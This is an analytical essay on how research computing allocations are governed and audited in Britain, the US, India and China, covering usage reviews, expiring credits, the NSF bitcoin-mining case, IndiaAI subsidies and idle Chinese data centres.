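JASMIN's scheduler uses a "fair share" rule. In a typical version, each waiting job has a priority score that rises the longer the job waits and falls if its group has used the machine heavily recently. Past use counts for less over time. For example, if its weight halved every week, 800 hours used three weeks ago would count as 100. A consortium that uses little this month therefore loses nothing and may move up the queue next month.

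The rule gives a consortium no reason to run jobs just to protect its allocation. But nobody has to explain low use or poor results, so the rule is closer to control than to accountability.

This may suit a facility where computing isn't the main shortage. When Zachariadis and colleagues replayed the real Anvil records, the machine was only a quarter full, and average waits were about 2 to 5 minutes whichever rule they used. The choice of rule mattered more on a crowded artificial workload, where the average wait was 113 minutes under first come, first served and 81 minutes under a rule that ranked jobs by size.

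DiRAC asks much more of its projects. It holds one main call a year, which its Resource Allocation Committee decides by peer review (UKRI, 2026). According to Basden's slides for DiRAC users, *Optimising RAC and system usage*, three panel members score the science of each proposal, and technical staff check whether the software is suitable and the requested time is reasonable. The science counts for 80% of the score and the technical case for 20%. The committee reviews about 67 applications a round, and Zachariadis and colleagues conclude that this kind of manual review limits British research computing more than the hardware does.

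DiRAC checks each project's use at the end of every quarter. A project below its threshold gets an email from Basden, and its leader is expected to reply. If a project falls short for two quarters running without a valid reason, the matter goes to the committee, which may take it into account in future awards. This process meets Bovens's full definition of accountability. But low recorded use triggers it, so the efficient researcher with 33% would get an email and the wasteful one with 83% would not.

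Past use also matters when a project applies again. UKRI requires applicants for DiRAC's longer thematic projects to show a record of productive use of high-performance computing. A committee may be able to tell productive use from mere consumption by reading the applicants' results, but it will learn little about the difference from the quarterly figures.

### Do expiring credits improve use?

There is a good case for expiry, because nobody can store computing time. A chip-hour unused in April is lost, even if the credit for it is still in someone's account. Suppose a machine supplies 1 million chip-hours a quarter and its projects hold credits for 4 million over the year. If they all wait until the last quarter, the machine can meet only a quarter of the demand. Bristol warns Isambard users about hoarding for this reason. It generally lets them carry hours from month to month but cancels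 any left when the project ends, and some awards also require minimum use each month or quarter.

Expiry works less well when a project has hours left but nothing useful to run. A researcher with 200 spare hours on the last day of the quarter will lose them at midnight whatever she does. She loses nothing more by running a pointless job, and it may lift her above the review threshold. For DiRAC, such a job is worse than an idle machine because it uses more power and may delay someone else's work. Electricity accounts for about £2 million of DiRAC's £5.5 million annual operating budget, according to Zachariadis and colleagues.

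Basden, a member of DiRAC's staff, proposes in his slides that projects be allowed to carry half their unused allocation into the next quarter, partly to avoid a rush at the end of the quarter and "needless jobs". The researcher with 200 spare hours could then carry over 100, which she would lose if she used up the 200 on a pointless job. She might still run the job to pass the review, unless DiRAC changed that rule as well.

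Basden also reports a trial at Durham, where staff wrote to projects halfway through the quarter if they seemed likely to use much less than their allocation. The projects could hand back time, which would then no longer count against them and could go to someone else. A few did, and Basden counts the trial a success, but most leaders ignored the offer and then underused their allocation. Leaders who were carefully protecting their records would have accepted the offer or found jobs to run, so many may not be watching their hours closely. If so, expiry probably causes less deliberate waste than the incentives suggest, but also does less to improve planning.

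Handing back unused hours is valuable because other projects want them. In the allocation round that Basden describes, requests for ordinary processor time in the first year came to 2.35 times what DiRAC had available.

The US Department of Energy's National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) takes time back from projects that are behind schedule, without waiting for them to offer it, and returns it to officials who can give it to other projects. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* shows how poorly awards can match needs. On 1 April 2024, only 27% of projects were on pace to use at least 90% of their award by the end of the year, while 7% had already used that much. Recovering time during the year gets it to projects that have run short, although a project that expects to lose hours may rush to use them before each check.

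None of these sources compares useful work before and after an expiry rule. Basden calls DiRAC's usage "generally excellent", but this measures reserved hours, which needless jobs would also raise. Expiry probably spreads demand over the year, but returning time early looks like a better way to reduce waste than a stricter deadline, since it frees hours without giving anyone a reason to use them on needless jobs.

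### When a job moves to another owner's machine

Britain is linking its separately run facilities into a federation, in which a job could start in one facility's queue and run on another's machine. Zachariadis and colleagues simulated two systems of 38,400 processor cores each over 30 days. In one scenario, one system was lightly used and the other was busy. With no link between them, jobs waited 128 minutes on average. When each job went wherever it seemed likely to finish soonest, the average fell to 4 minutes.

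The simple rule also moved nearly 6,000 jobs from A to B, the busy system. A more cautious rule, which moved a job only if the job would gain enough and the receiving system had room, cut these transfers to about 1,700. The average wait rose to 9 minutes, still far below the original 128.

Zachariadis and colleagues favour cautious rules because they worry that incoming jobs will crowd out a facility's own users. They compare the danger to Braess's paradox in road traffic, where a new road can make everyone's journey slower if each driver picks the fastest route. Their results don't show this effect. The simple rule gave the shortest average wait in three of their four scenarios and came close in the fourth. They didn't measure delays to local users separately, so the harm that the cautious rules are meant to prevent remains a reasonable conjecture.

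Facilities can share load more easily than responsibility. Suppose a student has an award on a machine in Bristol, and their job moves to Durham, where it reserves 100 chips and leaves most of them idle. Durham's staff can see this and kill the job, but they didn't make the award and can't reduce it. The funder can reduce the award but may see only a usage total from Bristol. Durham's own users wait longer and have no say over the job or the award. Unless the facilities agree in advance who receives the job's record and who must act on it, each can reasonably treat the waste as another's problem. Respondents to the survey named governance, charging between facilities and moving data among the obstacles to federation.

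The facilities also need an exchange rate, as the American ACCESS credit system has. If Durham's chips do 50% more work per hour than Bristol's and both facilities charge the same number of credits per hour, the student gets 50% more computing for her credits at Durham. An error of that size could hide substantial waste or make a careful user look wasteful.

Someone must also know who the student is. DiRAC (2024) admitted that it loses track of users who change university and forget to update their accounts, and that the first sign is often a bounced email. The leaders of small projects can identify each of their users, but DiRAC treats large consortia as a different case. A federation would send some of those users' jobs to operators who know them even less well.

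The common job record that Zachariadis and colleagues propose would help here because it would link every job to an account, a funder and the resources consumed. They also suggest lowering the future priority of users who persistently over-request, with mild penalties at first and a right of appeal. A record of over-requesting could move with the student from Durham back to Bristol, but somebody would still have to decide which facility penalises her.

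### A busy chip can still be misused

FAIR-Compute deals with waste and delay. None of its simulations includes a user who breaks the terms of a grant, and its efficiency measure wouldn't detect one. Someone mining cryptocurrency on research chips would keep them busy almost all the time and score close to 100%, while an honest researcher still debugging her program might score 20%. A funder that used the measure to choose which projects to investigate could easily pick the wrong ones. Zachariadis and colleagues do want facilities to pair the measure with some indicator of results, which might eventually expose a miner who published nothing.

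Isambard-AI's protection against diversion depends mainly on checks before a project starts and on the project leader. Only the leader can invite users, and the access terms restrict sub-accounts to employees of institutions named on the grant. If a professor leading a project broke these terms by inviting a friend from a start-up, the friend's hours would appear under his own name on the project's usage page. Bristol's staff might notice him if they compared the names with the grant. Otherwise, the professor who invited him would be best placed to query his hours.

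## US research computing: from the science agency to the student

American rules make the leader of a computing project accountable for everyone she adds to it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, pays for many of the supercomputers that American universities run. ACCESS, a programme that NSF also funds, allocates time on them. Suppose the professor who studies protein folding works in Ohio and wants to use a machine at a university in another state. ACCESS and the centre that runs the machine must both approve the request before her student can start a job there.

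### Who answers for what

NSF approves the allocation policies, but an ACCESS team writes them, and ACCESS's Allocation Coordinator interprets and enforces them. If the professor already has a research grant that passed peer review, ACCESS accepts that review of the science and assesses whether the computing methods and plan suit the research, whether the request fits the grant, and whether she will use the machine efficiently.

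The computing centre, which ACCESS calls a resource provider, can approve, change or refuse the professor's request to use its machine. Its staff also review the project's progress. They hold the records of each job, so they don't depend on her to report how much computing she has used.

The professor's title is principal investigator (PI), which is confusing here because she is NSF's agent and a principal only to her student. ACCESS gives her "primary responsibility" for the project and expects her to know what her collaborators are doing and how much they use. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires her to vet everyone she adds, make sure they follow the policy, and remove them as soon as they are no longer authorised. By adding people, she also attests that each account belongs to the right person. She also reports the project's results.

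The PI can have a co-PI or an "allocation manager", perhaps a junior researcher in her group, add users for her. But the use policy makes her responsible for vetting them, so she may have to answer for a user she has never met.

The student accepts the terms in her own name when she creates her account, and again every 12 months. She promises to compute only for the approved project, not to share her account and not to use the machines for financial gain. On Isambard-AI, a user's acceptance makes her employer responsible for what she does, but neither ACCESS's use policy nor its allocation policies require the student's university to supervise her computing. Universities do write rules on supervising users for their own machines, though they too tend to rely on the PI. The Penn State Institute for Computational and Data Sciences' *ICDS-ACI-P030 Access Control* (2020) makes PIs "responsible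 for all of their sponsored account users".

ACCESS relies on the university mainly to establish who the student is. ACCESS's *Important update* (2025) announced in September that every user needs an email address from the institution she says she belongs to. If one user's address doesn't match, ACCESS won't process any new request from the whole project. An out-of-date address can hold up everyone's work, which gives the PI a selfish reason to keep her list of users accurate. DiRAC, by contrast, may learn that a user has moved only when an email bounces. ACCESS's rule is a mild form of collective responsibility, and its penalty is small enough that few people would call it unjust.

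The PI, the computing centre and the organisations that grant access can each suspend the student's account, so any one of them can stop misuse once somebody has noticed it. Having several organisations with this power helps much less with detecting misuse. The PI has the clearest duty to watch the student, but the centre has a better view of her jobs, and the use policy doesn't require the centre to examine them. The policy does let ACCESS use its logs for monitoring and share them with cooperating organisations.

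A graduate student can also lead one of the smaller projects, with her adviser as co-PI. She is then primarily responsible for supervising jobs that she may be running herself. This probably does little harm when the allocation is small, but it removes the supervisor that the rest of the system depends on.

### Credits and the four tiers

ACCESS asks for more justification as requests get larger. It divides projects into four tiers.

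| Tier | Typical use | What the PI submits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Trying out a machine, small classes, student theses | An abstract | Usually within two weeks |
| Discover | Modest research projects | One page | Usually within two weeks |
| Accelerate | Research that needs substantially more computing | Three to five pages, for expert reviewers | Usually within two weeks |
| Maximize | Anything larger, with no general upper limit | A full proposal, for a review panel | Twice a year |

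Projects in the first three tiers receive ACCESS Credits, which the PI can exchange at a set rate for time on a particular machine if the centre agrees. She can't pass them to another project. Maximize projects don't use credits and instead request time on named machines.

A PI in one of the first three tiers gets at most half of her tier's credit limit at the start. Suppose the limit is 1,000 credits and she receives 500, of which her student wastes 150 on a badly written program. To get the other 500, she has to submit a progress report of up to three pages on what the project has achieved and how it used the machines. ACCESS can thus demand an explanation while it still has credits to withhold. It has less leverage over the final report, which is due only after the project ends.

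But the professor writes the progress report, and with 500 credits at stake she has a reason to leave the 150 out. ACCESS doesn't ask her for figures on how busy the chips were. The centre's records could show whether she misreported the hours the project used, but probably not whether a slow program was reasonable.

Unused credits expire, but much less often than DiRAC's. A project with a peer-reviewed grant can keep its credits for as long as the grant lasts, so it may face one deadline in several years, whereas a DiRAC project faces four a year. Maximize awards, the largest tier, usually last 12 months, and reviewers may cut a project's next award if it leaves a lot unused. Projects in this tier therefore have the strongest incentive to run needless jobs. However, the Maximize panel requires PIs to explain substantial underuse, so an efficient researcher can say that she needed less.

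ACCESS reviews larger projects more closely, and it allows a principal investigator one project for each peer-reviewed grant. A professor with four grants could therefore run four Discover projects, each approved on a one-page proposal. Each grant has passed its own review, which limits abuse, but no single reviewer has to look at all her computing together.

### Bitcoin on two university machines

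The best-documented misuse of NSF-funded computing predates ACCESS. NSF's Office of Inspector General (NSF OIG) investigates fraud and waste involving the agency's money, and reports to NSF's governing board and to Congress. The office's *OIG Semiannual Report March 2014* (2014) describes a researcher who used supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin, a digital currency that computers generate by doing many calculations. He used over $150,000 worth of computer time to produce bitcoins then worth $8,000 to $10,000.

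Each dollar of bitcoin therefore took at least $15 of computing. Mining on those terms made sense for the researcher only because he wasn't paying for the machines. When computing is free to users, they can gain by diverting it even if most of its value is lost. The $150,000 is the value of the machine time, and NSF didn't necessarily lose that much cash. If the mining kept other researchers waiting, they would have borne part of the loss.

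NSF OIG says it "received reports" of the mining but doesn't say who noticed it first. Both universities investigated and found that the researcher had no authorisation. He claimed to have been testing the machines, but neither university had approved any tests. He had connected remotely, and both universities thought he might have tried to hide his activity, in one case by using a mirror site in Europe. He lost access to every NSF-funded supercomputer, and NSF suspended him from awards across the federal government on NSF OIG's recommendation.

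The final penalty was milder than the investigators had wanted. By September 2014 they had finished without finding enough evidence of criminal intent. NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014* (2014) recommended that NSF debar him, or ban him from federal awards, for three years and recover the cost of the computing. NSF first proposed a five-year debarment, then negotiated a voluntary exclusion of 18 months with 100 hours of community service. NSF OIG reported this outcome in March 2016, about two years after the suspension.

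NSF also received the bitcoins, which were auctioned after their price had risen sharply. NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018) records that the sale returned almost $820,000 to the agency, more than five times the stated value of the computer time. This was luck, because NSF would have recovered almost nothing from the sale if the price had collapsed. Neither the 2016 nor the 2018 report mentions a separate repayment by the researcher.

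The host universities and the funder each did something the other couldn't. The universities knew what they had authorised, so they could reject the researcher's claim about tests. NSF could exclude him from all federal awards, while a university acting alone could only have closed its own machine to him, leaving him free to try another. NSF OIG reports no penalty for either university. That seems fair if they reported him promptly, and it avoids giving other hosts a reason not to report misuse.

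One detected case can't show how many miners went unnoticed, and the detection rate determines whether the penalty was large enough. The researcher's gain, g in the earlier model, was at most about $10,000 at the time. If NSF and its hosts catch 60% of miners, a penalty deters mining if the researcher would pay about $17,000 to avoid it. If they catch 10%, he would have to be willing to pay $100,000. Someone whose career depends on federal grants could easily be willing to pay $17,000 to avoid an 18-month exclusion. It's harder to believe that a researcher with no grant to lose would pay $100,000 to avoid one.

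ACCESS now forbids use for financial gain, and some centres are more explicit. The *User Policies* of the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) ban cryptocurrency mining for personal gain, and TACC may end a violator's access. But the miner's use was already unauthorised in 2014, so clearer wording would have helped mainly by making it harder to plead ignorance.

### When the university has to pay

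NSF treats universities more strictly when professors misuse grant money. In the same March 2016 report, NSF OIG describes a professor in Florida who paid her husband, who had no scientific background, for "helpful suggestions" on her publications. She also charged the wrong grants for the salaries of students and junior researchers. Her university repaid about $260,000 to NSF and the Department of Energy. It then reprimanded her, barred her from promotions and pay rises for three years and promised to monitor her grants closely.

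This is the second of Bovens's approaches, in which the organisation answers to the forum and then deals with the individual internally. It gave the university a financial reason to supervise her. Nothing comparable seems to have happened in the bitcoin case, for which NSF OIG mentions no bill to the researcher's employer. Much of the difference is probably because a university has to account for the grant money it receives, whereas ACCESS awards machine time to a project, and the hours never appear in the university's books.

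Financial responsibility can also make a university less candid. At a university in Texas, a PI was absent for nine of the first twelve months of an NSF award. NSF OIG found that the university had failed to oversee his graduate students while he was away and had taken nine months to tell NSF that he was resigning. A month before his last day, the university asked NSF to add a co-PI without mentioning that he was leaving. NSF suspended the award and later terminated it, which freed about $300,000.

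Another university found in a routine audit that a PI had falsified an ethics approval. It told NSF OIG and returned the associated $1.6 million award. NSF OIG then found three more false approvals in his other proposals. The two universities faced similar incentives but behaved very differently, so a funder can't assume that a host will report, even with strong rules. The second case also shows that the funder should keep investigating after a host reports, because a university may stop looking once it finds one offence. A computing centre that can see mining only on its own machine may do the same.

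### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) adds private companies to this chain. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024, combining federal supercomputers, cloud credits from industry, datasets and ready-made models (Granted, *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, 2026). It has supported more than 800 research projects and involved more than 25 private partners, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

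A company that donates cloud credits replaces the public computing centre and, to some extent, NSF. Like a university centre, it can see how much each account uses and can close accounts. It also owns what it gives away and can give less next year. If a student wastes donated credits, the company bears most of the cost, so NSF has less reason to check how they are used than it would with a machine it had paid for. The company may not check closely either, especially if it hopes the student will one day be a paying customer.

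Some of the pilot's reporting seems to serve the donors more than it checks the users. According to the pilot's notice about report templates for classroom projects, reproduced by the grant-search site Granted, the reports help with "strong engagement with resource providers", provide feedback and let the pilot publicise successes. A teacher whose class left its credits unused would still have to submit a report, but the stated purposes don't include detecting unused credits.

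On 1 September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with TACC under a five-year, $35 million agreement. The agreement has an end date, and MeriTalk reports that senators had only reintroduced a bill to formally establish the resource, so Granted's title overstates NAIRR's status by calling it permanent.

The centre will coordinate the organisations that supply computing, run the national portal, train and support users, collect their views and take over suitable functions from the pilot. These announced tasks do not include monitoring how researchers use the computing or penalising misuse. ExecutiveGov's *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* reported that the centre would "oversee" the suppliers, but NSF's word is "coordinate". A coordinator may have to ask a cloud company for records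 that an overseer could demand.

According to Granted's copy of the call for proposals, NSF will oversee the centre's award through a NAIRR Program Management Office, which may include staff from other agencies. When NSF issued the call, separate teams were still running the pilot's functions, and the centre was to plan how to take over those functions. NSF may later give the centre more duties, which could include monitoring, depending on its performance and the money available. The centre would then be checking suppliers that include the two institutions that lead it, both of which run large computing facilities.

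Each supplier will presumably monitor its own machines, as the centres in ACCESS do, until NSF assigns the task. NSF hasn't announced whether a company must report misuse of donated credits, whether a ban by one supplier applies to the others, or who combines the records of a researcher who uses several. The bitcoin miner used machines at two universities, both of which investigated him and could report to the same funder. A miner who split his jobs between a university machine and a company's cloud might look like a light user to each, and the company wouldn't be handling NSF's property.

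NSF is also adding regional intermediaries. Its State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs programme, announced in August 2026, offers $100 million for up to 10 hubs. Each hub will be a consortium of universities, state and local governments, charities and companies that pool resources to build and run computing for researchers in their area. NSF plans to pay for coordinating the consortium, developing its workforce and training academics, and expects the partners to help provide the machines. If a hub tolerates misuse, NSF can stop paying for this work, but the partners will keep the machines.

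## Public subsidies through cloud companies in India and China

India and many Chinese cities pay part of the bill when customers buy computing time from cloud companies, so a company earns more when it records more hours. India does this through one national scheme, and the Chinese cities use vouchers. By contrast, the companies that donate cloud credits to NAIRR earn nothing directly from the hours researchers use.

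### How India admits cloud companies

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.2 billion (a crore is 10 million). According to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, ₹4,563 crore of this is for computing. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the mission through a division called IndiaAI. The division keeps a list of approved suppliers and mostly leaves private companies to buy the chips.

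The first tender opened in August 2024. Bidders had to make 1,000 AI chips available, according to NDTV. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) reported that 19 companies bid and ten passed the technical review. For each type of chip, the lowest bid set the price, and other qualified companies could join if they matched it. An Nvidia H100 SXM chip cost ₹170 an hour, compared with a published market price of ₹480.

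With a fixed hourly price, a company and its customer can't increase the subsidy by agreeing on a higher rate. They would have to exaggerate the hours or the number of chips. But even the lowest bid was sometimes high. Another version of the H100 cost ₹252 an hour on its own, while a set of eight cost ₹9,966 an hour, nearly five times the price of eight single chips. The lowest bids for the single chip and the set came from different companies, and perhaps only one company had bid for the set.

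Customers can't freely choose among the listed suppliers. IndiaAI sends every request for a type of chip to the lowest bidder until that company has no capacity left, and then rotates requests among the others, according to Communications Today's *The IndiaAI GPU procurement makes progress*. This gives suppliers little reason to improve their service. It also makes it harder for customers and suppliers to collude, because a dishonest customer can't choose the most lenient supplier.

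### From application to payment

Researchers, students, start-ups, other small firms and government bodies can apply. IndiaAI expects an established researcher to have 150 citations, a paper in a reasonably well-cited journal, or an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each). A start-up needs official recognition, experience in AI, and either ₹5 million in annual revenue or ₹10 million in funding. These tests show who applicants are and give some idea of their competence, but can't show what they will run.

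The approval process depends on the size of the request and who pays. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research centre in Bengaluru whose project Amazon Web Services supported, summarises the scheme's End User Policy. Senior researchers get up to 5,000 chip-hours automatically if they pay the full price and chips are available. Students need an endorsement from their institution, and start-ups need clearance from a government-backed centre. A Programme Monitoring and Evaluation Committee decides all larger requests and all requests for a subsidy. It considers whether the project is clear, nationally important and socially useful, and whether the team has enough experience.

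Applicants must file between the 1st and the 25th of each month, and the committee publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next month. Someone who files on 25 March should therefore hear on 10 April, but someone who files a day late has to wait until 10 May.

IndiaAI usually subsidises up to 40% of the approved cost. At ₹170 an hour, 10,000 hours on an H100 cost ₹1.7 million, of which IndiaAI pays up to ₹680,000. The user pays the rest to the cloud company on its normal billing cycle. The tender quoted by NDTV commits IndiaAI to pay for the "utilised" services of approved projects, up to the approved subsidy, so a project that uses less than its award allows should cost the state less.

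It isn't clear that "utilised" means the chips were computing. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the start-up Sarvam received 4,096 H100s from the cloud company Yotta, and that the subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore of the ₹246.71 crore cost. The award was for six months, for which the tender's price was ₹139 an hour per chip. Renting 4,096 chips day and night for 180 days at that price costs ₹246 crore, almost exactly the reported figure. The budget therefore seems to cover reserved hours, the same occupancy measure that British facilities use.

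IndiaAI publishes little detail about proof of use. Users must start within 30 days or lose their approval. On its portal, IndiaAI promises restrictions on internet addresses, extra login checks and "regular audits", but it doesn't explain who carries out the audits or whether the auditors compare bills with machine records. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, the public register of awards, lists each applicant, organisation, supplier, number of chips, subsidy and project length. That is more than many grant schemes disclose, but the register has no column for hours used.

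### Chips offered, allocated and used

Indian officials usually publicise the number of chips that companies have offered. The number allocated to approved users is much lower, and the number in use is lower still.

| Measure | Chips | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | More than 45,000 | June 2026 | Financial Express |
| Allocated | 22,754 | November 2025 | Centre for Society and Policy, from IndiaAI's portal |
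| Allocated | 12,638 | Probably early 2026 | IndiaAI letter, reported by the Economic Times |
| Used | 7,418 | Probably early 2026 | The same letter |

The last two figures are third-hand. veda.ng, a personal website, repeats them from an Economic Times report on a letter that IndiaAI sent to its suppliers, and warns that MeitY hasn't published the series. The letter listed 33,099 committed chips, so users had been assigned 38% of them and were using 22%. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also reported in March that users were running about a fifth of the chips.

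The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research organisation, gives a higher figure in its critique *Democratising Compute in India* (2026). It counted 15,114 of around 40,000 chips as "in use" in February. That is also 38%, so it may have counted allocated chips as used ones. The fall in allocations since November is harder to explain. Projects may have ended or failed to start within 30 days, or the portal may add up all past awards.

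By August 2026 the Indian government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million chip-hours, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is only enough to run about 1,060 chips for a year. Sarvam's award alone is nearly 18 million chip-hours, so the total probably leaves out the companies building large models.

telecomlive blames slow installation, slow allocation and customers' lack of money. The last reason is easy to overlook in a subsidised scheme, but a start-up with a 40% subsidy still has to find the other 60%. Takshashila Institution puts more weight on bureaucracy, and argues that careful vetting replaces a cost in money with a cost in time.

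Under this scheme the supplier bears most of the cost of idle chips, because IndiaAI pays only for use. Suppliers therefore have good reason to look for other customers. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported in October that suppliers would probably sell to foreign companies. These sales would reduce waste but make the number of chips offered a less reliable measure of how much compute Indian users can get.

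### Who gains from a padded bill

Suppose the correct bill is 100 and the state pays 40%. If the cloud company records 25% more hours than it supplied, the bill rises to 125. The result depends on whether the user colludes with the company.

| | Honest bill | Company pads the bill alone | Company and user collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| User pays | 60 | 75 | 55, after a secret refund of 20 |
| State pays | 40 | 50 | 50 |
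| Company keeps | 100 | 125 | 105 |

If the company acts alone, it gains 25, taking 15 from the user and 10 from the state. The user therefore has a stronger reason than the state to check the bill, and she can check it more easily because she knows what she ran. This is the main protection that a partial subsidy offers. It fails if the company refunds her 20, because she and the company then each gain 5 at the state's expense.

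The protection also weakens as the subsidy rises. At 100%, the user loses nothing from a padded bill and the state loses the whole 25. Outlook Business reported that the government would offer a full subsidy to start-ups building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, and keep the 40% rate for other work. Sarvam's reported subsidy is 40% of its bill, so the full rate evidently didn't apply to the grant part of that award. But companies with the largest awards might have the least reason to query their bills.

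A company and a user who collude can gain more by inventing a whole job. If the company bills 100 for work that never ran, the two could split the 40 that the state pays. Idle chips make this easier, because the company doesn't have to turn away a paying customer to make the hours look plausible.

Deterring the smaller fraud needn't be expensive. At the earlier model's 10% audit rate, a combined penalty of 100 would, on average, cancel the colluders' gain of 10. But the auditors would need evidence that the company hadn't produced to satisfy them, such as power records or logs of chip activity. An invoice and a matching payment would confirm only that the two parties agreed on the amount.

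A subsidy also encourages waste even when everyone is honest. Suppose a job costs 100 to run and is worth 70 to a start-up. The start-up wouldn't run it at full price, but if the state pays 40, the start-up pays 60 and gains 10. The country has then used 100 of computing to produce 70 of private value. That may still be worthwhile if others benefit from the research, which is presumably why the committee asks about social usefulness.

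Neither IndiaAI's documents nor press reports on the scheme describe a proven case of padded hours. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the public register doesn't contain the hours an outsider would need to look for one.

The clearest public dispute is about what subsidised compute should be used for. Sarvam announced that it would offer a service for running openly available models, including several from China. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* describes a debate over whether a company with subsidised chips should build a business on foreign models. The paper agrees that Sarvam should answer for the capabilities it was expected to develop, but puts more of the blame on government policy. Running foreign models would be diversion only if Sarvam used the subsidised hours for it and its award did not allow that use.

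The state may also become a part-owner of Sarvam. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the subsidy was linked to instruments convertible into shares. A funding round then planned would value the company at $1.5 billion, making a 1% stake worth $15 million, more than the subsidy of about $11 million. A stake would let taxpayers share in any success, but wouldn't by itself show how Sarvam used the chips.

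### Computing vouchers in Chinese cities

The Takshashila Institution wants India to issue vouchers that users can redeem with any cloud company that meets open technical standards. Users would have to release their models and data in return. Chinese cities already issue computing vouchers, mainly to help start-ups that can't afford scarce chips. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that at least 17 city governments had promised them, and that a typical voucher was worth between $140,000 and $280,000. Shanghai announced another 600 million yuan of vouchers in July 2025.

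The terms vary from city to city. Under its December 2024 measures for the AI industry, Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year in "training vouchers" to companies, universities and research institutes that rent chips to train large models. The city covers up to 50% of the service contract, or 60% for a start-up, with a limit of 10 million yuan. At the full rate, a start-up reaches the limit with a contract of about 16.7 million yuan and pays any further cost itself.

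Cities generally redeem vouchers in one of two ways. The cloud company can deduct the voucher from the bill and claim the money from the city, or the user can pay in full and ask the city for a refund. The second method strains a young company's cash more but lets officials check the user's payment before they spend anything, although neither method shows whether the chips were used.

Shenzhen's formula also creates a risk that India's fixed prices avoid. Because the subsidy is a share of the contract, a company and a user could raise it by agreeing on an inflated price, even if they report the hours accurately. To detect this, officials would have to compare the price with what other customers pay. The 60% rate also increases the gain from inflating a bill. Colluders who add 25 to a bill of 100 would have 15 to share, compared with 10 in India.

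### China's idle data centres

While cities were subsidising customers, many local governments were also backing new data centres. By 2025, much of the new capacity had too few users. Two estimates of the idle share became widely known.

Caiwei Chen's *China Built Hundreds of AI Data Centers to Catch the AI Boom. Now Many Stand Unused*, published by MIT Technology Review in March 2025, gives the higher figure. It cites two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, which reported that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. That percentage is a maximum and covers only new facilities. Chen's interviews with people in the industry support the general picture of a glut but can't confirm the percentage.

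In July 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that data centres were running at only about 20% to 30% of capacity, but it published no measurements that would let readers check the figure. The two estimates look consistent, though they may draw on the same industry talk, and it is unclear whether they count chips that customers had rented but left idle. An idle rate of 70% to 80% is best treated as an informed guess about part of the sector.

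Chinese officials seem to have taken the problem seriously. Reuters described a nationwide review of data centres by the state planning agency and a plan to sell spare capacity through a national cloud service. The industry ministry was working with the three state telecoms companies to connect the centres, and common standards for the connections were due by 2028.

Pooling should help where one city has idle chips and another has a queue, as it did in the British simulations of linked machines. But many Chinese centres use different chips from one another, including Nvidia's and Huawei's, and a program written for one often needs rewriting for the other. Some centres are too far from their customers for work that needs an instant response. As in a British federation, the city paying for a job might depend on another operator for records of that job.

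### Rewards for building and for use

China's national targets emphasised computing capacity over its use. A plan that the industry ministry and other agencies issued in October 2023 called for more than 300 exaflops of computing power by 2025, where one exaflop is 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. A city could add to that total by installing chips, even if nobody used them.

In July 2024, China's planning agency and other government bodies set a target more closely tied to use, calling for data centres to fill at least 60% of their racks by the end of 2025. But a rack counts as full once it holds equipment, so a centre could meet the target without any customers.

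Chen adds that local officials in China are promoted by their superiors, and that a large, visible project can help them win promotion before anyone knows whether it will be profitable. She also reports that some developers seemed more interested in cheap power, land or state-backed loans than in selling computing time. The promotion explanation fits the pattern of building, but she doesn't support it with personnel records comparing the careers of officials who built centres with those of officials who made sure the centres were used.

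India's first target was also a number of chips (10,000), and MeitY announced in January 2025 that bidders had offered more than 18,000. The reported letter to suppliers shows that IndiaAI does track use, even though the government advertises capacity. More importantly, when Indian officials exaggerate demand, private suppliers are left with most of the idle chips, whereas a Chinese city that backed its own data centre shares the loss. This may tempt the city to issue vouchers to fill the centre, whether or not the jobs are worth running.

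### The case for paying through cloud companies

A subsidy scheme can start much sooner than a new public supercomputer, because cloud companies already have buildings, engineers and billing systems. India opened its portal in March 2025, about seven months after its first call for bids. Outlook Business reported that suppliers had installed about 17,300 chips by that June. The first tender also covered chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon, whereas a public supercomputer would have committed the government to one type of chip.

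Private suppliers also offered good prices. The Centre for Society and Policy estimates that an A100, an older Nvidia chip, costs about ₹160 an hour without subsidy on AIRAWAT, a state-run supercomputer. The lowest bids for a single A100 in the IndiaAI tender were ₹136 and ₹151 an hour before any subsidy, depending on the chip's memory. The comparison is rough because the services may differ, but it doesn't suggest that private suppliers made the scheme expensive.

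Private firms haven't been the main beneficiaries so far. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, government bodies ran 78 and start-ups and other small firms ran 76, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. When a public body runs a project, the state pays both the subsidy and the user's 60% share, so that body may watch the bill less closely than a start-up would.

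India is still buying public machines. It has ordered a 1.1-exaflop AI system, according to ANI, and the government will bear the cost of any unused hours.

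## US chip limits by country and agreements with Gulf governments

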